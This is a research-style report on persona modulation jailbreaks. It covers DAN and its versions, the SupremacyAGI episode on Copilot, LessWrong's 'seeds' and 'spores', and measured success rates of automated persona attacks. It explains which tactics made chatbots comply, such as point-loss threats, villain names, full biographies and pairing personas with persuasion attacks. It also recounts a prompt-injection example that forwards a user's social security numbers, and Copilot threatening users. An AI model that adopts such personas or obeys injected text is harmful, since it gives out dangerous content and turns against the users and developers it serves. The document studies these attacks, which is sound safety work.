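# Persona modulation attacks and the lasting alternative characters they give AI assistants

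## What is a persona modulation attack, and in what sense can its effect last?

A persona modulation attack is an attempt to make an AI model adopt a character that will comply with requests the model would otherwise refuse. Using only text, the attacker describes a person with a name, a temperament and a set of values, and has a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude speak as that person. ChatGPT users made the technique famous in December 2022 with DAN, a character supposedly free of all rules. Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues automated it in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023). One of their characters is an aggressive propagandist, which an attacker could use to produce disinformation.

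A persona modulation attack is a kind of jailbreak, an input designed to make a model produce what its safety training should prevent. Many jailbreaks involve no character. Some are strings of near-gibberish found by computer search, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suspect that these exploit something like a software bug. In a persona attack, the model still works normally and produces fluent, sensible text, but it writes as the wrong character.

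### How a text predictor comes to have a default character

Every chat model begins as a base model, which its developer trains on a vast body of text solely to predict what comes next. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic give the example of a short story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, not knowing that he has been after the same job for months. To predict well what David does next, the model needs some working account of what he wants. The same holds for a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum. A persona is a character that a model can speak as, with its own name, traits, values and manner. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter companion piece, compares personas with Hamlet, whose motives a reader can sensibly discuss although he never lived.

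A base model does not default to any of these characters. If asked for the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes how formatting the question as a dialogue between a user and an assistant makes an answer the most likely continuation. Researchers at Anthropic once strengthened this effect by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the real one. At that stage the assistant is one more persona, and only the prompt keeps the model in it.

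Later training, usually called post-training, makes that persona the default. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained a model on chat sessions that people had written. It then hired 40 contractors to rank the model's replies and used the rankings to train the model to give the kind of replies they preferred. Such training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what it will output for any given input. This report calls the resulting character the Assistant.

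Developers now specify this character at length. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, plays a crucial role in training. OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), notes that a language model can continue any input, but that OpenAI designs its models to play a single participant in a conversation.

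Marks and colleagues go further and argue that post-training mostly refines a persona already available in the base model, though they are unsure how complete that account is. Persona attacks do not depend on that account and can work as long as training makes the Assistant the default without removing the other characters, which is easy to show. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three openly available chat models to play 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and the models took on most of them to some degree. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant. They base this on measurements along the Assistant Axis, a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks how close its current persona is to the default.

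### What the model reads at the fifth turn

Suppose a company runs a cooking assistant on one of these models. In her first message a user asks it to talk like a rude pirate, and it does. In her fifth she asks how long to simmer a chicken stock. Before the model writes its fifth reply, the company's software hands it one long stretch of text, the context. A typical layout would be:

1. the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer or operator places before the conversation and that developers train models to give priority (here, that the product offers recipes and cooking advice);
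2. any saved memories, if the product has a memory feature that carries notes over from earlier conversations (here, perhaps, that the user is allergic to nuts);
3. all four earlier exchanges, including the request for a pirate and everything the pirate has said so far;
4. the new question about stock.

The model has no other access to the first four turns. OpenAI's developer guide to conversation state describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", so the conversation continues only because somebody supplies the earlier messages again. Newer interfaces resend them automatically, so a developer can just point to the previous reply. The old text is still part of the model's input, and OpenAI bills for it every time.

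A model's weights don't change when it writes a reply, so an installed persona (one that someone's text has put in the Assistant's place) lasts only while something in the context supports it. Without the pirate request and the pirate's four replies, the question about stock would go to the same model that existed before anyone mentioned pirates. A developer may later train on collected conversations, but that is a separate process that produces new weights. OpenAI says it does not train on data sent through its programming interface unless the customer explicitly consents. Training on persona jailbreaks has mostly worked against the attacker. According to Understanding AI, developers compiled huge collections of known jailbreaks and trained their models to resist them.

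A character may persist after the instruction that introduced it has left the context. In an example from OpenAI's guide to text generation, a developer puts the instruction to talk like a pirate in a field that applies to a single response. At the next turn of a linked conversation, the instruction is no longer in the context, but the pirate's reply is. Since a language model continues the text it has, several replies in pirate dialect probably make another one more likely, even without the instruction. This is an inference from how prediction works, and the guide does not report a test of it. Something similar could happen in very long ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI truncates in favour of the newest and most relevant material, sometimes without the user knowing. The text that introduced a character could be dropped while the character's later replies remain.

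### A change of voice and a change of conduct

When the user asks about the stock, the pirate insults her knife work and gives the correct simmering time. If she mentions that the pot sat out all night, he tells her to throw it away, with more insults. The persona changes the Assistant's manner but not its advice. Under OpenAI's specification, a request to speak like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing, because that default is a guideline, the lowest of the specification's five levels of instruction.

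Suppose the user now asks for the latest sports news. The specification describes a similar case, in which a recipe app's assistant should decline a question about sport and offer to help with cooking. If the pirate persona changes only the model's tone, the model still declines, but rudely. If the model gives the scores because a pirate wouldn't follow an app company's orders, the persona has changed what the model will do. Sharing football scores is harmless, but if the same change led the model to answer a question about poisoning a dinner guest, which the Assistant would refuse, it would be a successful persona modulation attack.

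How fully the model plays a role doesn't reliably show which of these has happened. Lu and colleagues had an automated judge separate replies in which the model fully assumed a role, with no mention of being an AI, from replies in which it still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's traits. A model can fully play a pirate and still give careful advice about food safety. In another of their tests, a model took on a role and then received a harmful question. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon. Their data also show that distance from the Assistant matters on average, but so does the particular character. Shah and colleagues checked the effect of a persona directly by giving the model the same request with and without it and comparing the answers.

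### Fiction, drift and hidden instructions

Three other things resemble a persona attack closely enough that people report them as one.

Agreed fiction is the most common case. A novelist asks for a villain's speech, and the Assistant writes it while still deciding, as an author would, what belongs on the page. The villain's opinions don't affect what the model will help the novelist do. This distinction between author and character matters less when the danger lies in the information itself, since a working recipe for a poison is just as usable inside a novel. Under OpenAI's specification, the Assistant may play characters, but the fixed safety rules outrank any instruction from a user. The specification lists attempts to confuse the Assistant into a different persona among the things that should not affect how it reads those rules. It also states that OpenAI's released models do not yet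 fully behave as it describes, and persona attacks that succeed do so because of that shortfall.

Persona drift is gradual movement away from the current persona during a conversation, and it can happen without an attacker. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant persona when the talk was about coding or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI, although nobody had asked for another character. The case studies found that a model could also leave the Assistant persona through a single jailbreak, through a user's slow escalation over a long conversation, or through the conversation's content alone. Slow escalation is hard to classify because a patient attacker can cause drift on purpose, and the transcript may look much like that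 of a lonely person who wanted company. The two cases differ in the user's intent, which a measurement inside the model does not reveal. A study of drift in emotional conversations can therefore show that a persona moves under ordinary pressure, but it doesn't give a success rate for attacks.

Hidden instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection, change the model's task but not its character. In OpenAI's example, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to email to her team. The last line of the pasted text is an instruction to search her email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. A model that obeys is still the Assistant, as polite as before, but it is no longer working for the user. If the hidden text instead described a character who ignores the rules, and the model took on that character, that would be a persona modulation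 attack, no matter who pasted the text.

### Three kinds of lasting effect

Shah and colleagues wrote that persona modulation lets an attacker enter an "unrestricted chat mode" and work with the model on tasks that take several steps. This claim concerns persistence within one conversation, where the transcript maintains the character. Their main measurements do not test it because they scored only the first reply to each harmful request, and they name the lack of full conversations as a shortcoming of the automated method. They continued chatting with the model in some hand-guided attacks, but they present those as examples and give no rate.

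Better evidence would come from making requests late in a conversation, after unrelated turns, and comparing the responses with those to the same requests in a conversation that never had the persona. Lu and colleagues report one case close to this. They told the model Qwen 3 32B to be a broker of insider-trading tips, and it gave unethical help. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its internal activity returned to the Assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. This is only one persona in one model, but it shows that a persona can fade while the text that installed it is still in the context. Supporting text may therefore not be enough to make a persona last, although it is necessary.

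A persona can survive into a user's later sessions only if text moves from one conversation into another, through a memory feature or a file that the software reloads each time. Reopening an old chat is different. OpenAI lets applications resume a stored conversation on another day or device, but the model then receives the old transcript again, so this is still one conversation. A proper test has to start a new conversation with none of the old messages, establish what the product saved, and check whether the model refuses less than it otherwise would. Evidence that someone can tamper with saved notes covers only part of this, because a false note about, for example, a nut allergy can persist without giving the assistant a new character.

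A character can also spread when people copy the text that produces it. In February 2024 a Reddit user found a short message that made Microsoft's Copilot speak as a tyrant named SupremacyAGI. The message went viral, and other users got the same tyrant, with threats and demands for worship. By the definition used here, this was an installed persona but not clearly an attack, since the reported replies were menacing but did not help anyone with a forbidden request. No lasting state inside Copilot connected these conversations. Each user installed the character anew, and Microsoft patched the exploit within days. Showing that a persona lasts in this sense requires testing the same text from separate accounts and on dated versions of the model, because one patch can end it for everyone.

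## What was DAN, and how do shared prompts carry a character from user to user?

Like the SupremacyAGI message, DAN spread by copying, but users kept it going for most of a year by rewriting it. It began in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when a Reddit user called walkerspider published a post titled "DAN is my new friend". He was a 22-year-old college student, according to a Washington Post report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, and the post rose to the top of Reddit's ChatGPT forum. He told Business Insider that he got the idea while scrolling through that forum, where other users were already making "evil" versions of the chatbot. He gave the existing idea of an alter ego a name and a prompt that other people could copy.

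### Two answers and a score

Kotaku's *Oh No ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* (2023) describes an early exchange in which walkerspider asked for the date and time and ChatGPT gave two answers. In its own voice, it said it couldn't know. As DAN, it gave the date as 14 December 2022 and the time as 12:32 pm, and claimed access to any information it wanted. ChatGPT had no live access to the web, so this was a bluff. DAN had no more information than the Assistant but didn't admit that it couldn't know.

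Later prompts reused the double answer, which put the cautious reply next to the compliant one, so users could see what the persona had changed. The first DAN did not fully replace the Assistant, since both characters appeared in the same reply. In the Washington Post's example, DAN called its thoughts on Hitler "complex and multifaceted" and ended with a reminder to stay in character. That reminder stayed in the context, like the pirate's earlier replies to the cook, and may have helped keep the model in character as DAN.

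Over the following year DAN went through at least 13 versions, by Understanding AI's count, as users replaced the prompts that OpenAI patched. DAN 5.0, which a user called SessionGloomy posted on 4 February 2023, added a threat. According to Vice, the character started with 35 points, lost four for every refusal and would cease to exist when the points ran out. The score existed only as words in the conversation, and nothing would have happened to ChatGPT at zero. If the threat worked, it was presumably because the model was continuing a story, and characters in stories who fear death tend to give in.

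The evidence that DAN worked is weaker than its fame suggests. SessionGloomy claimed that DAN 5.0 could write violent stories, endorse discrimination and make detailed predictions about the future. Pirate Wires' *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt* called the results mixed. One user got a tame joke about women by threatening to take away the character's points. Another got ChatGPT to name North Korea as the most inefficiently managed country, though Pirate Wires doubted that this broke any rule. Screenshots are poor evidence of how reliably the prompt worked, because people post the attempts that succeed.

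The creators cared little about getting any particular forbidden answer. SessionGloomy told Inverse that jailbreaking had gone quiet and that he wanted to "join the leagues" of DAN creators. Fortune (2023) reported that Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington who wrote many jailbreaks, treated each refusal as a puzzle. Inverse found that most of the prompts then in circulation depended on role-play. One borrowed from Star Wars, and another gave the chatbot an invented psychological disorder.

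### Counting the copies

The press followed a few famous prompts, but *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The paper counted 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks, based mostly on labels that users of these platforms had attached. The collection misses DAN's first weeks. Its earliest jailbreaks from Reddit's ChatGPT forum date from February 2023, and its first record of DAN is from a different forum on 8 January that year.

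To trace families of prompts, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreaks by edit distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. They converted this distance into a similarity score and linked prompts that scored above 0.5. An algorithm then found 131 groups with many links inside and few to the outside. Because the method groups prompts by wording alone, a copy of a DAN prompt with a few numbers changed stays in the same cluster, while a prompt that describes the same character in new words would fall outside it. The most typical prompt in the DAN cluster has a scoring system like that of DAN 5.0 but with different numbers. It starts with ten points, takes away five for a refusal and adds five for an answer in character.

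Shen and colleagues don't say how many of the 131 clusters rely on a persona, and they describe only the eleven largest, listing ten typical keywords for each. DAN or a variant of the name appears in the keywords for five of these clusters, and other named alter egos appear in three more. The remaining three depend at least partly on something else: a pretend developer mode, a claim that this conversation is an exception to the usual ethics, and a demand for answers in the form of a story. The count of eight in eleven is rough because it is based on keywords, and the proportion may not hold for the 120 smaller clusters. A separate analysis also suggests that personas are common. It found that most of the jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts about games and stories, many of which ask ChatGPT to play a character. Shen and colleagues note that this makes it hard to filter out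 jailbreaks by meaning without also catching innocent role-play.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, reused the released data, which had grown beyond the 1,405, and found its "jailbreak" labels too loose for training a detector. Of 2,674 distinct entries, they set aside 1,036 as single-purpose role-play, typically a long story meant to draw explicit content from a poorly safeguarded model. They kept only about 900 as universal jailbreaks, prompts that a user can combine with any harmful request. DAN is universal in this sense, unlike a character who exists only inside one erotic story. Such stories probably account for part of the 9%.

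### Who kept the prompts alive

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' data, 632 shared only one. A small group of 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active account, on Discord, shared 36 over 250 days and quickly moved them from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

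On average, two accounts shared each small cluster, and it circulated for 42 days. The eleven large clusters passed through an average of 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord together supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks, and in some months all of them. From September, websites such as FlowGPT supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues explain that users had begun to publish a prompt and a model together as a ready-made service, and used the forums more to advertise it. One cluster took 109 days to get from Discord to a website, compared with an average of 23. Its authors had asked one another to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection.

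The results reported by Shen and colleagues only weakly support their suggestion that the most famous prompts worked best. They tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and counted a success only when the reply answered the question. Without a jailbreak, the model answered 41% of the time, largely because it was willing to discuss topics such as political lobbying. It answered 68.5% of the time with prompts from the eleven large clusters, and 64.4% of the time with 129 prompts from the obscure clusters. Sixteen of those 129 prompts worked more than 95% of the time. Prompt length didn't clearly affect success either, although authors kept making their prompts longer. A prompt's fame seems to have depended a good deal on luck and on who promoted it. Publicity did not quickly stop effective prompts from working. Five succeeded more than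 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for over 240 days.

The tests also measured DAN's manner separately from its conduct. Despite its reputation for recklessness, the character almost never used abusive language. Software that scores text for such language flagged only 0.01% of the replies to prompts from the DAN cluster, compared with more than 22% for a cluster whose prompts demanded swearing in every sentence.

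### Votes on JailbreakChat

In 2023 a website called JailbreakChat helped people find out which prompts still worked. Anyone could submit a prompt, and the site listed it after a brief check. Users with an account voted it up if it worked and down if it didn't, and could change their vote later. The site ranked prompts by net votes. A newcomer could copy the top one, add a request and paste it into ChatGPT without understanding why it worked.

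Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site from February to December 2023 and tracked the votes for 76 universal prompts. A developer-mode prompt led on 9 June, and newer prompts displaced older ones over the year. Votes do not measure how often people used a prompt, so the researchers simulated usage. They assumed that novices choose prompts in proportion to net votes, so a prompt with 300 votes attracts three times as many novices as one with 100. They assumed that experienced users choose in proportion to how fast a prompt is gaining votes.

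By this estimate, jailbreaks changed slowly. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data, which combined the simulated JailbreakChat usage with the prompts they had kept from Shen and colleagues' collection. The detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, so most jailbreaks in use at the end of the year still looked much like those used at the start. The assumption about novices may make the change look slightly slower than it was, because old prompts have had longer to collect votes. Even so, the result is consistent with a few people modifying familiar prompts and many others copying them.

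### A tyrant from a single question

The Copilot message of February 2024 had none of DAN's role-play instructions. It was a question that assumed Copilot had a new name and that the law required users to worship it. In typical replies, Copilot accepted both assumptions and added details of its own, calling itself the user's superior and master. When one user pushed back, it threatened pain, torture and death, none of which the question had mentioned. According to Understanding AI, after Microsoft's patch the chatbot responded to the same question by insisting on being called Copilot.

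A short prompt can evidently bring out an elaborate character if the model has already learned a stock figure that fits. For Copilot's SupremacyAGI, an obvious candidate is the domineering machine of science fiction, though nobody has traced the character's origin. Most of SupremacyAGI was therefore never in the message that people copied, whereas the DAN prompt described at length what its character would do.

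### Seeds and spores

In 2025 some users began to spread characters without intending any attack. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 post by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, described people who believed they had awakened a conscious being in their chatbot. These personas closely resembled one another, writing at length about spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Their users published the results on Reddit, often as manifestos. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a surge from the beginning of April, mostly among people using GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

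Lopez distinguishes two kinds of text that these users share. A seed is a short prompt, usually a paragraph or two, for bringing out this sort of persona in anyone's chatbot. A spore is a stored description of one particular persona, which its user can use to revive the persona in a new chat or move it to another company's model. Most spores are for private use, though some users circulate theirs widely. Lopez writes that most seeds resemble jailbreaks in form. But the people who post them generally think they are helping a friend, or a whole population of friends, and aren't trying to get answers that the Assistant would refuse. Seeds and spores install a persona, but they are not usually attacks by the definition used here.

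She gathered her evidence by hand, looking through hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, and recording 115 cases. She guesses that there are between 2,000 and 10,000 in all, but is not at all confident of this. When she tried a few seeds on GPT-5, she judged that about half produced roughly the right kind of persona, though she had no comparison group.

All of this comes from people who chose to post. Someone who pasted in a seed and got an ordinary reply had no reason to write about it, and someone with a private companion may never have mentioned it publicly. Lopez also found very few full transcripts, so she usually can't say how much coaxing came before the awakening, or what ChatGPT's memory feature had put into the context. The post is good evidence that such texts circulate and that the personas resemble one another, but it can't show how often a seed works.

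Commenters on Lopez's post disputed the comparison with parasites. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist objected that she had studied the texts closely but had hardly studied the people, and argued that a user who sincerely believes a sentient being needs help and posts on its behalf is acting out of misguided altruism, which needs no more explanation than a Christian handing out Bibles. Another commenter preferred her approach, because claims of sentience help a text spread whether or not they are true. Nostalgebraist answered that this is itself a claim about human psychology, since the text spreads because of what people believe when they read it. That seems right, and it applies to DAN as well. People copied DAN for fun and status and copied seeds out of something closer to devotion, so wording alone would not predict the spread of either. A third commenter challenged Lopez's statement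 that most cases were parasitic, and she agreed that she had probably overstated it and changed the text.

### How much of the character is in the text

Another reply suggested that a seed might only trigger something the model does readily. The comparison was with prion diseases, in which a misfolded protein makes its neighbours misfold but passes on hardly any information, because they could already fold that way. One commenter informally tested two models by giving them the output of a program that strings together random new-age phrases. Both replied with more mysticism, although nobody had written that text to carry a persona. Scrambled extracts from real mystical books had no such effect, so the trigger perhaps needs to make some sense. Other replies noted that Anthropic's Claude models also drift into spiritual language in some long conversations, even though their training data should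 predate the 2025 posts.

A better test would try each of several seeds on several models. If the persona's name and opinions follow the seed from model to model, they come from the text. If each model produces much the same persona whatever the seed, most of the character comes from the model. DAN's name and disregard for rules would probably follow the prompt, since they spread intact for months. Spores should carry a persona more reliably than seeds, because their authors write down the details of one individual. For spiral personas in general, the commenter's experiment suggests that most of the character comes from the model, but it used only a handful of prompts on a public comparison site.

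Users can lose a character that depends heavily on one model if the company running the model withdraws it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, many users mourned their companions as they would a friend or lover. OpenAI restored the model within days after a campaign, but Lopez noticed the phenomenon declining that month. Some users had already carried their spores to other companies' chatbots. Others published manifestos, hoping that later models would train on them. This would carry the character through a model's weights instead of through prompts, but Lopez offers no evidence that it has worked.

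With that possible exception, each user had to recreate the character from copied text. Only that text persisted, along with a few people willing to fix it. The DAN cluster in Shen and colleagues' data stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because of OpenAI's patches. DAN's name still appeared at the end of November in a different cluster, where users had moved the character into a fictional story.

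## How well do automated persona attacks work?

The people who wrote DAN revised one prompt for most of a year and judged each version by trying it out. In 2023 Shah and colleagues had a language model do most of the writing and counted how often its characters worked. They wrote a single prompt by hand, which got GPT-4 to act as a research assistant and invent characters for whatever forbidden topic they gave it. By their estimate, a successful attack takes one to four hours by hand, while the automated version runs in seconds. Forty-five attempts on one topic cost them less than $3.

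### GPT-4 writes the characters

Shah and colleagues listed 43 categories of harm that AI companies' usage policies banned, from copyright violation to terrorism. For each category, GPT-4 wrote a test question, five personas likely to answer it harmfully, and three prompts for each persona. The researchers ran every prompt three times, which gave 45 replies per category and 1,935 per model. They tested GPT-4 itself, Anthropic's Claude 2 and the open model Vicuna-33B. For comparison, each model also answered every question 20 times with no persona.

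GPT-4 also judged the replies, classifying each by whether it contained harmful content related to the category. With the personas, the harmful-response rate (the share of replies that a judge classes as harmful) rose from 0.23% to 42.48% for GPT-4, from 0.23% to 35.92% for Vicuna and from 1.40% to 61.03% for Claude 2. (One sentence in the paper swaps the figures for Claude 2 and Vicuna, but the abstract and the tables match the figures given here.) Claude 2 had the highest rate even though GPT-4 had written the prompts and the researchers had developed the method on GPT-4.

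The 185-fold increase given for GPT-4 in the abstract is less precise than it sounds. Without a persona, 0.23% of GPT-4's 860 replies were harmful, which is only two replies. With one more harmful reply in that baseline, the increase would have been about 120-fold, and with one fewer, about 365-fold. The rise of 42 percentage points would barely change in either case.

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 300 replies themselves and found 120 of them harmful. Of the replies the judge flagged, 91% were harmful by the researchers' standard (its precision), but it flagged only 66% of the harmful replies (its recall). The published rates are therefore probably too low. If the judge had the same precision and recall on all of GPT-4's persona replies, the true rate would be about 59%, not the published 42%.

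A bigger difficulty is that many of the test questions were mild, because GPT-4's own safety training stopped it from writing very explicit ones. For the category "advocating for genocide" it wrote a question about population control methods, and for disinformation it wrote one about how someone might spread their perspective widely. An ordinary chatbot would answer both harmlessly. In such cases the experiment shows that a persona can lead a model to give a harmful reply to an innocent question. That is a real change in conduct, but it doesn't show that a persona can get a model to do something it had refused to do.

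The rates also varied enormously by topic, as this selection from the 43 categories shows:

| Category (% of 45 replies judged harmful) | Claude 2 | GPT-4 | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting xenophobia | 100.0 | 97.8 | 91.1 |
| Promoting disinformation campaigns | 86.7 | 77.8 | 84.4 |
| Encouraging tax evasion | 53.3 | 77.8 | 71.1 |
| Promoting harassment or bullying | 75.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
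| Advocating for genocide | 66.7 | 2.2 | 15.6 |
| Encouraging illegal hacking | 48.9 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Spreading computer malware | 8.9 | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| Encouraging theft | 8.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The personas were best at producing ugly opinions and much worse at hacking, malware and theft, although tax evasion was an exception. The overall average counts a paragraph of bigotry as one harmful reply, just as it would count working malware. In one of the paper's examples of a successful attack, on illegal activities, GPT-4 recommended manipulation, disinformation and blackmail in a sentence each and added that such methods were highly unethical. A criminal would probably learn little from that. Propaganda is different because the text itself does the damage and needs no technical merit.

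The researchers got more dangerous material when a person edited the generated prompts and kept talking to the model, which took 10 to 30 minutes per attack. One conversation produced instructions for making methamphetamine so detailed that the paper blacks out parts of them. But the paper gives no success rate for these conversations, and its automated test covered only first replies.

### The same personas on newer open models

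Lu and colleagues retested the attack in their 2026 study of the Assistant Axis. They sampled 1,100 persona-question pairs from Shah and colleagues' material and gave them to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. At least some of the questions were more pointed than the one about population control, including one that asked for strategies to make a ransomware attack succeed. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of responses were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions with no persona. These rates are for the models as released, before the researchers altered their internal activity.

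DeepSeek-V3 judged the replies this time, and it agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200. Prompts written by a 2023 model still worked most of the time on open models released well after it. The success rates were higher than in 2023, but the judge, the questions and the models were all different, so the increase doesn't show that models became easier to fool.

By contrast, Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2026) report in *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* that they could not reproduce the attack, because the model they tried kept flagging the prompts as violations of usage policy. The results may differ because Lu and colleagues used open models, which anyone can run without a company's filters, though neither study tested this explanation. A company that hosts its own model can also train it against attacks that researchers have reported.

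### Full biographies and repeated tries

Collu and colleagues gave the model a character's full biography in ordinary chat messages, whereas Shah and colleagues had put short character descriptions in the system prompt where the model allowed it. Collu's team used 40 questions from the set that Shen and colleagues had used to test DAN and related prompts, with ten each on physical harm, malware, hate speech and fraud.

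Their most informative experiment gave the model only a character's name, with no biography. Asked directly, GPT-3.5-turbo refused 39 of the 40 questions and answered one with a warning. Playing someone called James Smith, it answered five, all with warnings. Playing a character whose name ChatGPT had suggested for a villain, it answered 27, 17 of them without a warning. The questions were the same throughout, so the difference comes from what the model associates with the name. Google's Gemini-1.5-flash refused every direct question but answered 14 as James Smith, so playing any character at all removed much of its protection. Playing one character with the title "Dr.", Gemini answered 28 questions and GPT-3.5-turbo answered four.

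With full biographies, the attack produced dangerous information for 38 of 40 questions on GPT-3.5-turbo, 40 of 40 on Gemini-1.5-flash, 39 of 40 on GPT-4o-mini and 40 of 40 on GPT-4.1-mini. On Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek V3, the researchers tried only two questions, 20 times each. Both models gave dangerous information on both questions, though not in every run. Gemini-2.5-flash, for instance, refused one of them in 3 of its 20 first replies. This shows that the attack can work on these two models, but not how well it would do on the other 38 questions.

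The scores near 100% depend on how Collu and colleagues counted successes. In the automated runs on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, they held 20 conversations per question and counted the question as a success if any one of them worked. GPT-4.1-mini refused one of the hate-speech questions in 12 of the 20 conversations and another in 10, yet both count as successes in its score of 40 out of 40. A single attempt is therefore less likely to work than the 100% score suggests, but the attack was still strong by any measure, because the model rarely or never refused most of the other questions.

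Collu and colleagues also left some refusals out of the score. They used a second copy of the target model to help prepare each attack, and for GPT-4o-mini this helper refused to write the final request in 113 of 800 runs. They discarded these as pipeline failures. For the one question that GPT-4o-mini "survived", the helper refused every time. Leaving these refusals out is defensible because an attacker could switch to a helper that refuses less often, but it means the score doesn't count the model's own refusals to help prepare an attack.

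Repeating a harmful request can produce successes without a persona. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 replies to each of a set of unaltered harmful requests. For half of the requests, a fairly strict automated judge counted at least one reply as a success. A proper control for the automated persona runs would therefore also ask the model each plain question 20 times, but those runs have no such control.

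### Fewer refusals, but not always more harm

A persona can stop a model from refusing harmful requests without making it much more likely to give harmful answers. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find general-purpose personas, keeping those that drew the fewest refusals over 40 rounds. They then tested the best ones on 520 openly harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell from 98.7% to 1.3%, but its rate of harmful answers rose only from 4.8% to 5.0%. GPT-4o showed the same pattern. Instead of refusing, both models mostly changed the subject or gave harmless answers.

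The personas were far more effective in combination with other attacks. One existing method, which rewrites a request in persuasive terms, got harmful answers from GPT-4o 54.6% of the time on its own. Adding a persona raised the rate to 71.2%, and on GPT-4o-mini it raised the rate from 48.1% to 68.1%. Personas also made most other attacks more successful, though one combination lowered the rate on GPT-4o by a few points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona weakens the model's tendency to refuse and the second attack takes advantage of this.

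The gain looks smaller in the severity scores. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also rated each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5. When the persona was added to the persuasive rewriting, more replies counted as "unsafe", but average severity hardly changed on GPT-4o-mini and fell slightly on GPT-4o, from 3.30 to 3.14.

These personas most likely had much less effect alone than those of Shah and colleagues because they were not matched to the harmful request. An aggressive propagandist has an obvious motive to write disinformation, whereas Zhang and colleagues deliberately looked for characters with no tie to any particular request. Without a second attack, such a character gives the model no reason to produce the harmful content. The difference in questions probably matters too, since a blunt request is easier to recognise as harmful than a mild one.

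Not every persona helps the attacker. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) combined jailbreaks with 15 role prompts that users had shared. The success rate was 14% with no role. Adding a role changed it by between −10 and +50 percentage points, so at least one role made the model considerably safer. The effect also depended on the attack. On the small, old model Llama-2-7B, a conscientious persona raised the success rate of one jailbreak by 56 points and another by 4, but did not raise that of a third.

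### Frontier models in 2026

All the rates so far come from models that are old, small or both. Tests of current frontier models are larger and stricter, but they don't measure the effect of personas separately.

Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, has the closest thing to a persona result. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, attacked three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the reply as harmful. DAN-style role-play was one of six fixed disguises that Franco applied to the requests, along with ciphers and similar tricks, and he pools their results. The disguises succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%). He did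 not run them on Fable 5.1.

The pooled figures still show that a ready-made DAN prompt, pasted in once, almost never works against Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. There were exactly six times as many attempts as requests, so each disguise was evidently tried once on each request. Even if every success came from role-play, its success rate would be about 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

A character written for a particular attack may do better. Franco's one-shot persuasion attack, which draws on role-play, appeals to authority and hypothetical scenarios, succeeded on 3.00% of requests against Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. An attack that tries many rewordings and adjusts them based on the model's replies reached 8.52%, 5.02% and 8.75% respectively. Franco doesn't report how many of the successful prompts contained a character. He also used a newer attacker model against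 Fable 5.1, which may partly explain that model's higher rates.

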